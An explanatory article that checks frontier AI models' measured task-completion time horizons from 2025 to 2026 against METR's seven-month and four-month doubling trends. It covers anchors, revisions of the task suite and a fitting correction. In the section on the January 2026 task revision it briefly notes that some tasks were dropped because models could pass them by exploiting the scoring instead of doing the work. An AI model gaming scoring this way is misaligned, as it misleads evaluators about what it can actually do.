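# Did later frontier AI models follow the seven-month or the four-month task-horizon trend?

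## What the two trends claimed, and when

An AI model's time horizon measures how long a task it can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled human needs for it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests the most advanced AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR tested models from 2019 to early 2025 on a common set of software tasks and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. The horizon seemed to double faster among models from 2024 and early 2025, perhaps every three or four months, but METR had data on only a handful of those models.

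Forecasters used both figures. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. METR has continued to measure new models, so anyone can test each rate out of sample. Such a test is only useful with models that came after the claim, so the dates of the claims matter as much as the rates.

### How METR measures a time horizon

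Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks from three collections for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest 66, which METR wrote for the purpose, are single steps from a programmer's day that take one to thirty seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. METR calls these software atomic actions (SWAA). Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take humans between one minute and thirty hours. One mid-length task, at 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. The last seven are the machine-learning research problems of RE-Bench, which take eight hours each. METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now labels the measurements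 from this period Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1).

METR then timed people on the tasks. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 HCAST tasks that had no human timings.

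Each model then attempted each task about eight times, working through a simple program that let it run commands on a computer. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Where a task has a sliding score, METR set a pass mark at the level of human performance. To turn these results into a single number, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each model:

p(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

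Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of h and β are fitted so that the curve lies as close as possible to the model's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Results on tasks of the same family tend to be similar, so each task in a family of n is weighted by 1/√n in the fit.

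A made-up example with two tasks shows how the 50% time horizon is calculated. Suppose a model succeeds six times out of eight on a task that takes humans 15 minutes, and twice out of eight on a task that takes them 4 hours. Its odds of success are 3 to 1 on the first task and 1 to 3 on the second, so the natural log-odds are +1.10 and −1.10. On a logistic curve, the log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Going from 15 minutes to 4 hours takes four doublings, so the line reaches zero, a 50% chance of success, after two. The 50% time horizon is therefore 1 hour, even though the model never attempted an hour-long task.

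The same line gives the horizon at other success rates. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, or a log-odds of 1.39. The line drops by 0.55 with each doubling of task length, so it reaches 1.39 about two and a half doublings below 1 hour. The model's 80% time horizon is therefore roughly 10 minutes. In METR's data, the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. From here on, "horizon" without a percentage means the 50% time horizon.

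A model with a one-hour horizon can fail tasks shorter than an hour and complete longer ones. METR's announcement of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks of less than 4 minutes and succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about 4 hours. The success rate falls gradually between those lengths, and the horizon is one point in that decline.

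### The slower trend

METR published the announcement on 19 March 2025. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date, defined as the day its developer first announced it publicly, and fitted a straight line to the points. A straight line on such a plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The first version of the paper fitted the trend line to eleven frontier models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, which had a horizon of 59 minutes. The doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The current version adds OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, and gives a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. Both round to seven months. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds, so the horizon doubled nearly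 twelve times between GPT-2 and o3, in a little over six years.

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months, 8 for four months, and 16 for three months.

METR's confidence intervals do not rule out a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, even though it lies well outside both of them. Kwa and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the task families, tasks and individual runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The intervals show how much the slope depends on which tasks and runs were included, but they assume that one line fits the whole period and do not test whether it does.

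The resampling justifies some confidence in the slope. If METR happened to choose tasks that AI models find easy for their length, every model's horizon would be too high, but the slope would barely change. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues say they trust the trend more than any particular model's horizon. An exponential also fits the points very well (an R² of at least 0.96 in the first version), while a straight line through the unlogged horizons and a hyperbola both fit badly. They did not try curves with more parameters because they thought eleven points were too few to support them. These curves included a double exponential, in which the doubling time itself shrinks and which looks the same as a plain exponential over a short period.

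METR's plain-language claim was much looser than its statistical one. In the announcement, METR was "fairly confident" that the trend was roughly right "at around 1-4 doublings per year", which means a doubling time of three to twelve months and includes both trends. Anyone who scores later models against "METR's prediction" has to choose between the central line of March 2025 and this wider range, because models whose task horizons grew at the faster rate would depart from the central line but stay within the range.

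Long-run forecasts depend far more on the slope of the trend than on the level of the horizon. METR estimated that a tenfold error in every horizon would shift the arrival of a given capability by only about two years. Kwa and colleagues made a similar comparison by extrapolating from o1, an OpenAI model with a 39-minute horizon, to a horizon of one working month (167 hours). That takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the historical pace. The date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

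### Where the four-month figure came from

The faster trend comes from the same paper, where it began as a check on the slower one. GPT-2 and GPT-3 solve none of the longer tasks, so their points on the plot depend on the SWAA tasks, which take a few seconds each and which METR built and timed differently from the rest. The early part of the line might therefore have reflected the change in task type. To check this, Kwa and colleagues dropped the SWAA tasks, fitted a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 alone, and tested whether extending it backwards (retrodiction) matched the trend since 2019. The two trends agreed, though in the current version of the paper the recent growth rate is about 20% faster than the rate since 2019.

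Narrowing the window further, to models from 2024 only, shortened the doubling time to about three months. The first version gives the more exact figure of 104 days in its comparison with another benchmark. Kwa and colleagues did not offer this as their forecast. They said extrapolating from such a short window was not robust, and they had low confidence in the combined 2024 and 2025 fit because it used six models. In an appendix, they wrote that if growth kept exceeding the 2019 to 2023 slope, future work should test whether the change was statistically significant.

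Kwa and colleagues had a reason to take the recent models seriously. Around 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions, rewarding them for the final outcome. Kwa and colleagues reasoned that if this training caused the faster pace, the pace might last, since the training might lengthen horizons at lower cost than increasing model size. Or developers might have made a single jump by collecting the easy gains from a new technique, and the old pace would then return. They thought a lasting speed-up more likely than not. The announcement also leaned that way, and reported that a fit to 2024 and 2025 alone brings month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. A doubling time of about three months reproduces that number. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes to a month-long task's 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or about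 4.3 years at seven months each and 1.9 years at three.

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, used METR's plot to estimate a doubling time of 3.5 months from 2024 onward, and noted that this estimate rested on few data points. Jurkovic was also a co-author of METR's paper. They weighed the estimate against the seven-month trend and settled on a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. This median is close to the later "four months", but it was a judgement that blended several trends, and the interval includes seven months.

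METR published its first results for o3 on 16 April 2025. In the discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter again gave the pace of the previous year as a doubling every 3.5 months. The commenter guessed that horizons would keep doubling every three to four months on well-defined tasks that a computer can score, because reinforcement learning works best on those, and every seven months on more realistic work. On that view, both trends could hold, each for a different kind of task. A computer can score all of METR's tasks.

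The earliest dated use of "four months" for METR's own tasks is in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (14 July 2025). METR had estimated horizons on benchmarks in mathematics, science, robotics and other fields, and remarked that its software tasks were not an outlier in showing horizons of about 100 minutes that had doubled roughly every four months since 2024. The 100-minute figure suggests that METR was including o3, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour. The same study also found a median doubling time of about four months across nine outside benchmarks, with a range from 2.5 to 17 months, according to the summary reproduced in *Jolting Hypothesis Confirmed* (2025), a blog post published the next day. This second figure does not cover METR's own tasks.

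AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, an illustrated explainer for general readers, stated most directly that horizons doubled every four months in 2024–2025, compared with every seven months over 2019–2025. It added that an estimate from one year's data is less robust. The explainer gives only the date of its latest update, March 2026, so it is unclear whether AI Digest used the four-month figure before or after METR did.

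The estimate of the faster trend was still unsettled in the summer of 2025. The first version of the paper gave a doubling time of 104 days for the models of 2024, and the revised version gives 143 days, or 4.7 months. July's figure of "four months" lies between the two. In the revised version, Kwa and colleagues also report that o3 sits above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Their abstract says only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024", and their confidence in the recent fit is still low, though it now includes seven models instead of six. AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* describes seven months as METR's official conclusion and the speed-up as an unofficial one, which METR had found hard to tell from noise. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on METR's re-measurement of January 2026, gives the original hint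 as three to five months and calls it "pretty speculative".

The 212-day version of the slower trend dates from 19 March 2025, and o3 is the first record-setting model that can be used to test it. The 207-day version cannot be tested on o3, because its estimate already includes o3. For the faster trend, a doubling time of about three months was reported in March 2025, with a caveat. The four-month figure dates from 14 July 2025, and only models released after that day are a fair test of it. It implies half as much growth in a year as a three-month doubling time, so a model exactly on the four-month line would support the July figure but fall well short of what the 2024 models alone seemed to suggest in March.

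### What each rate implied for the end of 2025 and of 2026

Projecting a task horizon from a doubling time requires an anchor, the date and horizon from which the projection starts. For a claim made in March 2025, the natural anchor is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes in late February. For a claim made in July, it is o3, at 110 minutes in mid-April. The table applies each doubling time to both anchors and projects to the ends of 2025 and 2026. Those dates are 10 and 22 months after the first anchor, and 8.5 and 20.5 months after the second.

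| Doubling time | Growth per year | End of 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | End of 2025, from o3 | End of 2026, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | End of 2026, from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 2.6 hours | 4.3 hours | 8.7 hours | 14 hours |
| 4 months | 8× | 5.6 hours | 8.0 hours | 45 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 months | 16× | 9.9 hours | 13 hours | 159 hours | 209 hours |

From either anchor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3, the four-month rate implied a horizon about twice as long as the seven-month rate by the end of 2025, and about five times as long by the end of 2026. A twofold gap is small enough that the choice of anchor can change which trend a result fits. If the best model at the end of 2025 had measured 5 hours, it would have been nearly on the faster trend counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and almost a full doubling above the slower one. Counted from o3, it would have been close to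 the slower trend and well short of the faster one. The anchors are also uncertain. In April 2025 the LessWrong commenter put o3 at about 1.5 hours and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 54 minutes, both below the figures in the paper.

By the end of 2026 the choice of anchor matters much less, because the slower trend gives a horizon of at most 14 hours and the faster trend gives at least 45. The slower trend stays within the range that the original tasks can measure through the end of that year, but the faster one, if it held, would exceed it during the year. The longest task in TH1 takes a human 30 hours, and the April 2025 commenter already expected that METR could not measure a 16-hour horizon with HCAST.

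## Scoring the models released in 2025

Between April and November 2025, after METR had published the seven-month trend, developers released eight leading models that METR later measured. When both trends are projected from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own horizon, half of the eight results are closer to the seven-month trend and half to the four-month trend. A lower starting point puts more of the results closer to the four-month trend, and so does using METR's revised task suite of January 2026.

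METR also measured smaller and open-weight models that year, such as o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b. Both trends describe the best models, so these weaker releases do not test them.

### The calculation

A projection needs an anchor horizon H₀, the number of days t from the anchor to the new model's release, and a doubling time d. The predicted horizon is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Seven months is 213 days and four months is 122. Comparing the prediction with the measurement gives an error in doublings:

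error = log₂(measured horizon ÷ predicted horizon)

An error of +1 means that the model's horizon was twice as long as predicted, and −1 means that it was half as long. Each result also implies a doubling time, the one that would have led from the anchor exactly to the measured horizon:

implied doubling time = t ÷ log₂(measured horizon ÷ H₀)

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, 268 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the anchor, which has a 59-minute horizon. On the seven-month trend, 268 days is 268/213 = 1.26 doublings, which multiplies 59 minutes by 2.39 and gives 141 minutes. On the four-month trend, it is 268/122 = 2.20 doublings, a factor of 4.58, which gives 270 minutes. METR measured 173 minutes, so the error is log₂(173/141) = +0.29 doublings against the seven-month trend and log₂(173/270) = −0.64 against the four-month trend. Going from 59 to 173 minutes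 takes 1.55 doublings, so the implied doubling time is 268/1.55, or about 173 days (5.7 months).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, 273 days after the anchor. For that date, the seven-month trend gives 1.28 doublings and a horizon of 143 minutes, and the four-month trend gives 2.24 doublings and 278 minutes. METR measured 289 minutes, or 2.29 doublings, which is 1.01 doublings above the seven-month trend and 0.05 above the four-month trend. The implied doubling time is 273/2.29, or 119 days (3.9 months).

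One model from that week was nearer the slower trend, and another was almost exactly on the faster one. The step between them was 0.74 doublings in five days, a rate of about one doubling per week. Implied doubling times are informative only over long gaps, because the noise in the two measurements stays about the same size however short the gap is.

METR's evaluation report called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an "on-trend improvement" over OpenAI's GPT-5, which shows how loosely a single result can fit a trend. METR gave the model a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5 had come out 104 days earlier with a horizon of 138 minutes, so even the seven-month trend would have led to about 194 minutes. That is above the measured value, though well within the interval.

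### Where the projection starts

The calculation above starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own score on 24 February 2025. It could also start from METR's fitted trend line, which was much lower on that day. A least-squares fit through the horizons of the eleven original models gives about 38 minutes for that date. METR's March 2025 forecast, which extended the trend line, implies nearly the same value. It predicted a one-month horizon (167 hours) in late 2029, about eight doublings of 212 days later, and 167 hours halved eight times is 39 minutes.

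The ratio of 59 to 38 is 0.63 doublings, so moving to the lower anchor adds 0.63 to every error. The gap between the two trends' predictions starts at zero and grows with time:

gap in doublings = t × (1/122 − 1/213)

The gap between the two trends was 0.18 doublings when o3 was released and 0.96 when Opus 4.5 was released. It did not reach 0.63, the difference made by the choice of anchor, until late August 2025. The choice of anchor therefore affects the score more than the choice of trend for every model up to and including GPT-5.

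The 38-minute value on METR's trend line is the better anchor for testing whether the line predicted later horizons, while 59 minutes is better for measuring how fast horizons grew after METR made its claim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already well above the line when METR drew it, so a projection from 38 minutes counts that existing lead as growth by later models.

The 59-minute anchor has its own weakness, because it is a single noisy measurement of the model that held the record. A record-holder's score is more likely than most to include some good luck, and an anchor that is too high makes later growth look too slow.

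The slower trend's line gives 38 minutes for 24 February 2025, which is an unnatural starting point for the faster trend. If the faster trend instead starts from its own line, fitted to only the six models of 2024 and early 2025, it starts at about 63 minutes, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own score.

### The eight results

The table uses the TH1 horizons that METR listed in January 2026, when it announced its revised suite. Horizons are in minutes. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the seven-month trend and the second is for the four-month trend. The implied doubling time uses a starting horizon of 59 minutes.

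| Model | Release in 2025 (days after anchor) | Measured horizon (95% interval) | Predicted from 59 min | Error from 59 min | Error from 38 min | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April (51) | 94 (48–165) | 70 / 79 | +0.43 / +0.25 | +1.07 / +0.89 | 2.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May (87) | 86 (44–144) | 78 / 97 | +0.14 / −0.17 | +0.77 / +0.47 | 5.3 months |
| Grok 4 | 9 July (135) | 109 (48–235) | 92 / 127 | +0.25 / −0.22 | +0.89 / +0.41 | 5.0 months |
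| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August (162) | 114 (56–215) | 100 / 148 | +0.19 / −0.38 | +0.82 / +0.26 | 5.6 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August (164) | 138 (68–281) | 101 / 150 | +0.46 / −0.12 | +1.09 / +0.52 | 4.4 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September (217) | 122 (59–252) | 120 / 202 | +0.03 / −0.73 | +0.66 / −0.10 | 6.8 months |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November (268) | 173 (81–411) | 141 / 270 | +0.29 / −0.64 | +0.93 / −0.01 | 5.7 months |
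| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November (273) | 289 (110–1,268) | 143 / 278 | +1.01 / +0.05 | +1.65 / +0.69 | 3.9 months |

When both trends start from 59 minutes, all eight models did better than the seven-month trend predicted, and six did worse than the four-month trend predicted. The average error is +0.35 against the seven-month trend and −0.24 against the four-month trend. The median implied doubling time is a little over five months. Some of these models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, did not beat the best model already released, which lowers both averages.

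With a starting point of 38 minutes, all eight models are nearer the faster trend. The average error against the slower trend rises to +0.98, so the models had about twice the horizon METR's line predicted. When each trend starts from its own line, the average error is still +0.98 for the slower trend and is −0.34 for the faster one, so the faster trend overestimated the horizons by much less than the slower trend underestimated them.

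The choice of anchor also explains why o3 could look like a clear break from the seven-month trend in April 2025. METR had compared o3 with the long-run trend line, and o3 was about one doubling above it. If the seven-month trend instead starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 51 days before o3, then o3 was only 0.43 doublings above it.

People who followed the numbers in 2025 mostly described progress as moderately ahead of the slower trend. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) said that capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend". *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, described progress on software horizons as "on or somewhat above trend". CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, an explainer for the public, put o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max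 one to three months ahead of its predicted curve. The table's figures are similar. Multiplying each model's error in doublings by the doubling time gives those four models leads of 1.8 to 3.2 months over the slower trend, counted from 59 minutes.

#### How much the intervals allow

With a starting point of 59 minutes, both trends' predictions fall inside the 95% interval of every model in the table, so no single 2025 release could have ruled out either trend. With a starting point of 38 minutes, the seven-month trend's prediction falls just below the interval for o3 (45 minutes, against a lower bound of 48) and GPT-5 (65 against 68), and further below it for Opus 4.5 (92 against 110).

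These intervals overstate the uncertainty in the ratio of two models' horizons, because part of the error comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share, and that part cancels in the ratio. The intervals are also lopsided. Opus 4.5's upper bound is 4.4 times its estimate because TH1 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to set a tight upper limit on a strong model's horizon.

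Luck on particular tasks does not cancel out, and the 2025 horizons depended on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, notes that METR's suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, where most of the year's progress took place. The post also argues that the logistic fit makes a steady exponential almost inevitable, since solving one more task is nearly enough to keep a new model on the line. That makes the straightness of the line less impressive, but it is a weaker objection to the scores here, because a fit that tends to produce exponentials could produce one at either rate. However, if one or two extra successes can move a horizon by a large fraction of a doubling, an error of 0.2 or 0.3 in the table is too small to interpret.

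The published TH1 horizons for the same models also changed by similar amounts. When GPT-5 came out, the LessWrong user tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's figures as 137 minutes for GPT-5, 110 for Grok 4 and 92 for o3. In METR's January 2026 list, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are within a minute of those values and o3 is at 94 minutes, but the revised version of METR's paper puts o3 at about 110. The difference between 94 and 110 minutes is 0.23 doublings. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went from 162 minutes to 173, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at 56 minutes in the January list rather than 59.

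#### Starting from o3

Only the last five models in the table can test the four-month figure, because they came out after METR gave it in July. The natural anchor for that test is o3, with a TH1 horizon of 94 minutes, and using it changes the results again. GPT-5 is almost exactly on the seven-month trend, with 136 minutes predicted and 138 measured. Opus 4.5 is 0.58 doublings above the seven-month trend and 0.20 below the four-month one. On average, the five models are 0.04 doublings below the seven-month trend and 0.62 below the four-month one.

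On the original tasks, the models released after July kept almost exactly to a seven-month doubling time, counting from o3. Much of the year's apparent speed comes from the jump between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which a projection starting from o3 leaves out. Either starting point may be a poor one because it relies on a single model, and o3's measurement may have been high by chance.

### The same models on new tasks

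In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53 of those it kept, which brought the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Each revision changed a task's definition, its human time or both. Most of the removals and edits dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

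The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for the strongest models, and Opus 4.5's upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks and estimated the lengths of the other 26. If those estimates are too high, so are the measured horizons of the models that solve the tasks.

METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 scores, including four of the eight in the table above. It left out some models that were no longer available and others that had been well behind the frontier. Comparing the suites fairly requires anchoring each model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the same suite, which is 56 minutes on TH1 and 60 minutes on TH1.1. All the values predate a correction METR made in March 2026.

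| Model | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon (95% interval) | Error against 7 months, TH1 → TH1.1 | Error against 4 months, TH1 → TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 | 121 (74–201) | +0.51 → +0.77 | +0.33 → +0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 (58–170) | +0.21 → +0.34 | −0.09 → +0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 (117–480) | +0.53 → +1.06 | −0.04 → +0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 (170–729) | +1.09 → +1.13 | +0.13 → +0.18 |
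| Average | | | +0.58 → +0.83 | +0.08 → +0.32 |

On TH1.1, all four models had longer horizons than the four-month trend predicted. The seven-month trend's predictions are too low even when it starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own horizon, the anchor that favours it. It predicts 71 minutes for o3, 102 for GPT-5 and 146 for Opus 4.5, each below the lower end of that model's interval. On TH1, the intervals did not rule out the trend's predictions for any of these three models from a comparable anchor.

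The averages exaggerate the contrast with the earlier table because METR re-measured the stronger releases. On TH1, counted from 59 minutes, the four models it re-measured averaged +0.51 against the slower trend, while the four it left out of the January release averaged +0.19. The arrows in the table avoid this problem because each compares two scores for the same model. They show an average shift of about a quarter of a doubling, but more than half of that comes from GPT-5, and the score for Opus 4.5, the latest and strongest model, hardly changed.

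#### The change of testing software

At the same time, METR moved its testing from Vivaria, a platform it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Models work through a program that gives them tools and manages their attempts, and changing that program can change how well they do. METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks with both platforms.

Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. The horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 changed by less than 10%. Comparing scores task by task, METR found a statistically significant difference for only two models, GPT-4o and o3, and both did better on Vivaria. On the new suite, the two platforms gave similar horizons for the three models METR tried, with o3 at 116 minutes on Vivaria and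 119 on Inspect.

METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes, and o3's results support this. Its horizon rose on the new suite even though the new software lowered it on the old tasks. Sonnet 4.5 better shows how much a score can change when the tasks stay the same. At 122 minutes it fit the slower trend better than any other model, but at 164 minutes its error from the 59-minute anchor is +0.46 against the slower trend and −0.30 against the faster one, so it would support the faster trend instead.

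### Why the fitted doubling times fell

METR also refitted its trend lines, and two of the three became much steeper.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time on TH1 (95% interval) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models since 2023, four months (122 days) is just outside the TH1 interval and well inside the TH1.1 interval. Seven months is outside both, though only two days outside the TH1 interval. METR gave no intervals for the fits since 2024.

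The long-run figure stayed about the same partly because METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and instead combined their TH1 horizons with the TH1.1 results. In a least-squares fit, a point's effect on the slope is proportional to how far its date is from the average date. The three oldest models are years from the average, so they largely determine the slope of the long-run trend, and their values were the same in both fits.

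The models whose horizons changed most had little effect on the slope of the long trend line because they were released near the average date of the joined series. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, but its release date is almost exactly the average, so its fall lowered the line without tilting it. The original GPT-4 of March 2023, which fell by 35%, is also fairly close to the average. GPT-4o came out after the average date, in May 2024, so its fall from about 9 minutes to between 5 and 6 slightly flattened the line and offset part of the effect of the newest models' longer horizons.

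When the fit begins in 2023, the same two GPT-4 versions become its earliest points. Because they are then far from the average date, lowering their horizons makes the line much steeper. Dropping Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which were missing from the January release, leaves the TH1 doubling time almost unchanged at about 164 days. Using the published re-measurements for the two GPT-4 versions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 then reduces it to 131 days, METR's figure.

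About three-fifths of that change comes from the two GPT-4 versions and a tenth from GPT-4o. A little over a quarter comes from o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the models released after METR stated the slower trend. Re-measuring those three alone would have shortened the doubling time from 164 days to about 154.

The fit since 2024 includes neither of the 2023 models, so they can't explain why its doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The horizon estimate for GPT-4o, one of the earliest models in the fit, went down, while the estimates for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, among the latest, went up. Over such a short period, these changes are enough to alter the slope noticeably. The 109-day and 89-day fits also use somewhat different sets of models.

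### New models or new tasks

In March 2025, METR estimated that the task horizon of models released since 2023 was doubling every 191 days. Adding the later 2025 models while keeping the old task suite shortened the estimate to 165 days, and changing the suite shortened it to 131. In doublings per year, the pace rose from 1.9 to 2.2 to 2.8, so roughly a third of the increase came with new models and two-thirds with new tasks. The split is approximate because the March fit left out the very short SWAA tasks.

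Scoring the new releases directly attributes more of the gain over the slower trend to the new models than comparing fitted rates does. On TH1.1, the four re-measured models beat the slower trend by an average of 0.83 doublings, and 0.58 of that, about 70%, was already present on TH1. The two splits differ because the fitted rate depends on how METR scored GPT-4, while a projection from Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not use GPT-4. The split based on that projection is the relevant one for testing what happened after March 2025.

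*METR time horizons now 10x year* presents the January 2026 update as confirming that horizons have doubled faster since 2024. The models released from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward support this, since they outpaced the slower trend on both suites. But most of the drop in doubling time from 165 days to 131 comes from lower scores for models from 2023 and 2024, not from later releases.

The drop may still be a real correction. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite, and GPT-4's old scores may have been too high. METR also notes that the 131-day figure falls inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weak reassurance because the interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept 155 of the original 170. A change of that size with so much overlap suggests that the added tasks differ in kind from the old ones. METR thinks this is likely,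 and says it chose them without rigid selection criteria.

A trend in time horizons therefore depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR (2026) concedes in its notes on the measure's limitations that the range of work its suite samples from is not well defined, and that different reasonable ways of extending it could produce quite different trends. The seven-month and four-month figures both came from the March 2025 suite, so a later model's score on another suite reflects both the doubling time and the choice of tasks at once.

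## Scoring the models released in 2026

By early 2026 the two trends were far enough apart that a single strong model could clearly fit one better than the other. If both trends start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their predictions for a model released in February 2026 differ by 1.2 doublings, about twice the effect that the choice of starting point had on the 2025 scores. Every record-setting model that METR measured between February and May 2026 was above both trends, and so closer to the four-month one. Over the same months the measurements became less precise, because the best models could solve most of the tasks in METR's suite.

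### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected what it called a regularization mistake in its horizon estimates. Regularization adds a penalty to a fit to discourage extreme coefficients. A penalty on the slope β makes METR's logistic curve flatter.

A flatter curve gives a strong model a longer horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, which is a log-odds of 1.39. If the log-odds fall by 0.55 with each doubling of task length, they reach zero after about 2.5 doublings, and the horizon is 11.5 hours. If they fall by only 0.50, that takes about 2.8 doublings, and the horizon is 13.7 hours. Flattening the slope by less than a tenth lengthens the horizon by about a fifth, even though the model's success rate on two-hour tasks is the same.

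METR first estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, then corrected it to 12.0 hours, a drop of 0.27 doublings. The correction lowered the horizons of other recent models by up to 20%. METR had fitted its January doubling times of 131 and 89 days to uncorrected horizons, so both are probably a little too short.

### Claude Opus 4.6 against both trends

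Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes on the TH1.1 suite. If horizons double every seven months (213 days), they grow by a factor of 3.08 in 346 days, which predicts 3.1 hours for Opus 4.6. If they double every four months (122 days), they grow by a factor of 7.14, which predicts 7.1 hours.

METR's corrected estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon is 12.0 hours. A seven-month doubling time predicted 3.08 hours and a four-month doubling time predicted 7.14 hours, so the estimate is almost four times the first prediction and 1.7 times the second. In doublings, the errors are log₂(12.0/3.08) = +1.96 and log₂(12.0/7.14) = +0.75. Going from 1 hour to 12 takes 3.58 doublings, which over 346 days implies a doubling time of about 97 days (3.2 months).

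The 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the faster trend's prediction of 7.1 hours but not the slower trend's 3.1. On TH1.1, the slower trend's predictions for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were already below those models' intervals, but by much less.

The result also holds under a different curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the logistic curve depends heavily on how well a model does on very easy tasks. A few failures there tend to flatten the curve and lengthen the 50% horizon. Reasonable alternative curves shorten the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Taking the full 35% off Opus 4.6 leaves 7.8 hours, which is 1.3 doublings above the seven-month trend and 0.1 above the four-month trend.

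### The record-setting models

The table extends the 2025 scores to the three models that raised the record on TH1.1 between December 2025 and May 2026. Horizons are in hours, and both trends start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes. Where numbers are paired, the one for the seven-month trend again comes first.

| Model | Release (days after anchor) | Measured horizon | Predicted | Error in doublings | Implied doubling time |
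|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 (290) | about 6 | 2.6 / 5.2 | +1.2 / +0.2 | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 (346) | 12.0 (5.3–66) | 3.1 / 7.1 | +2.0 / +0.7 | 3.2 months |
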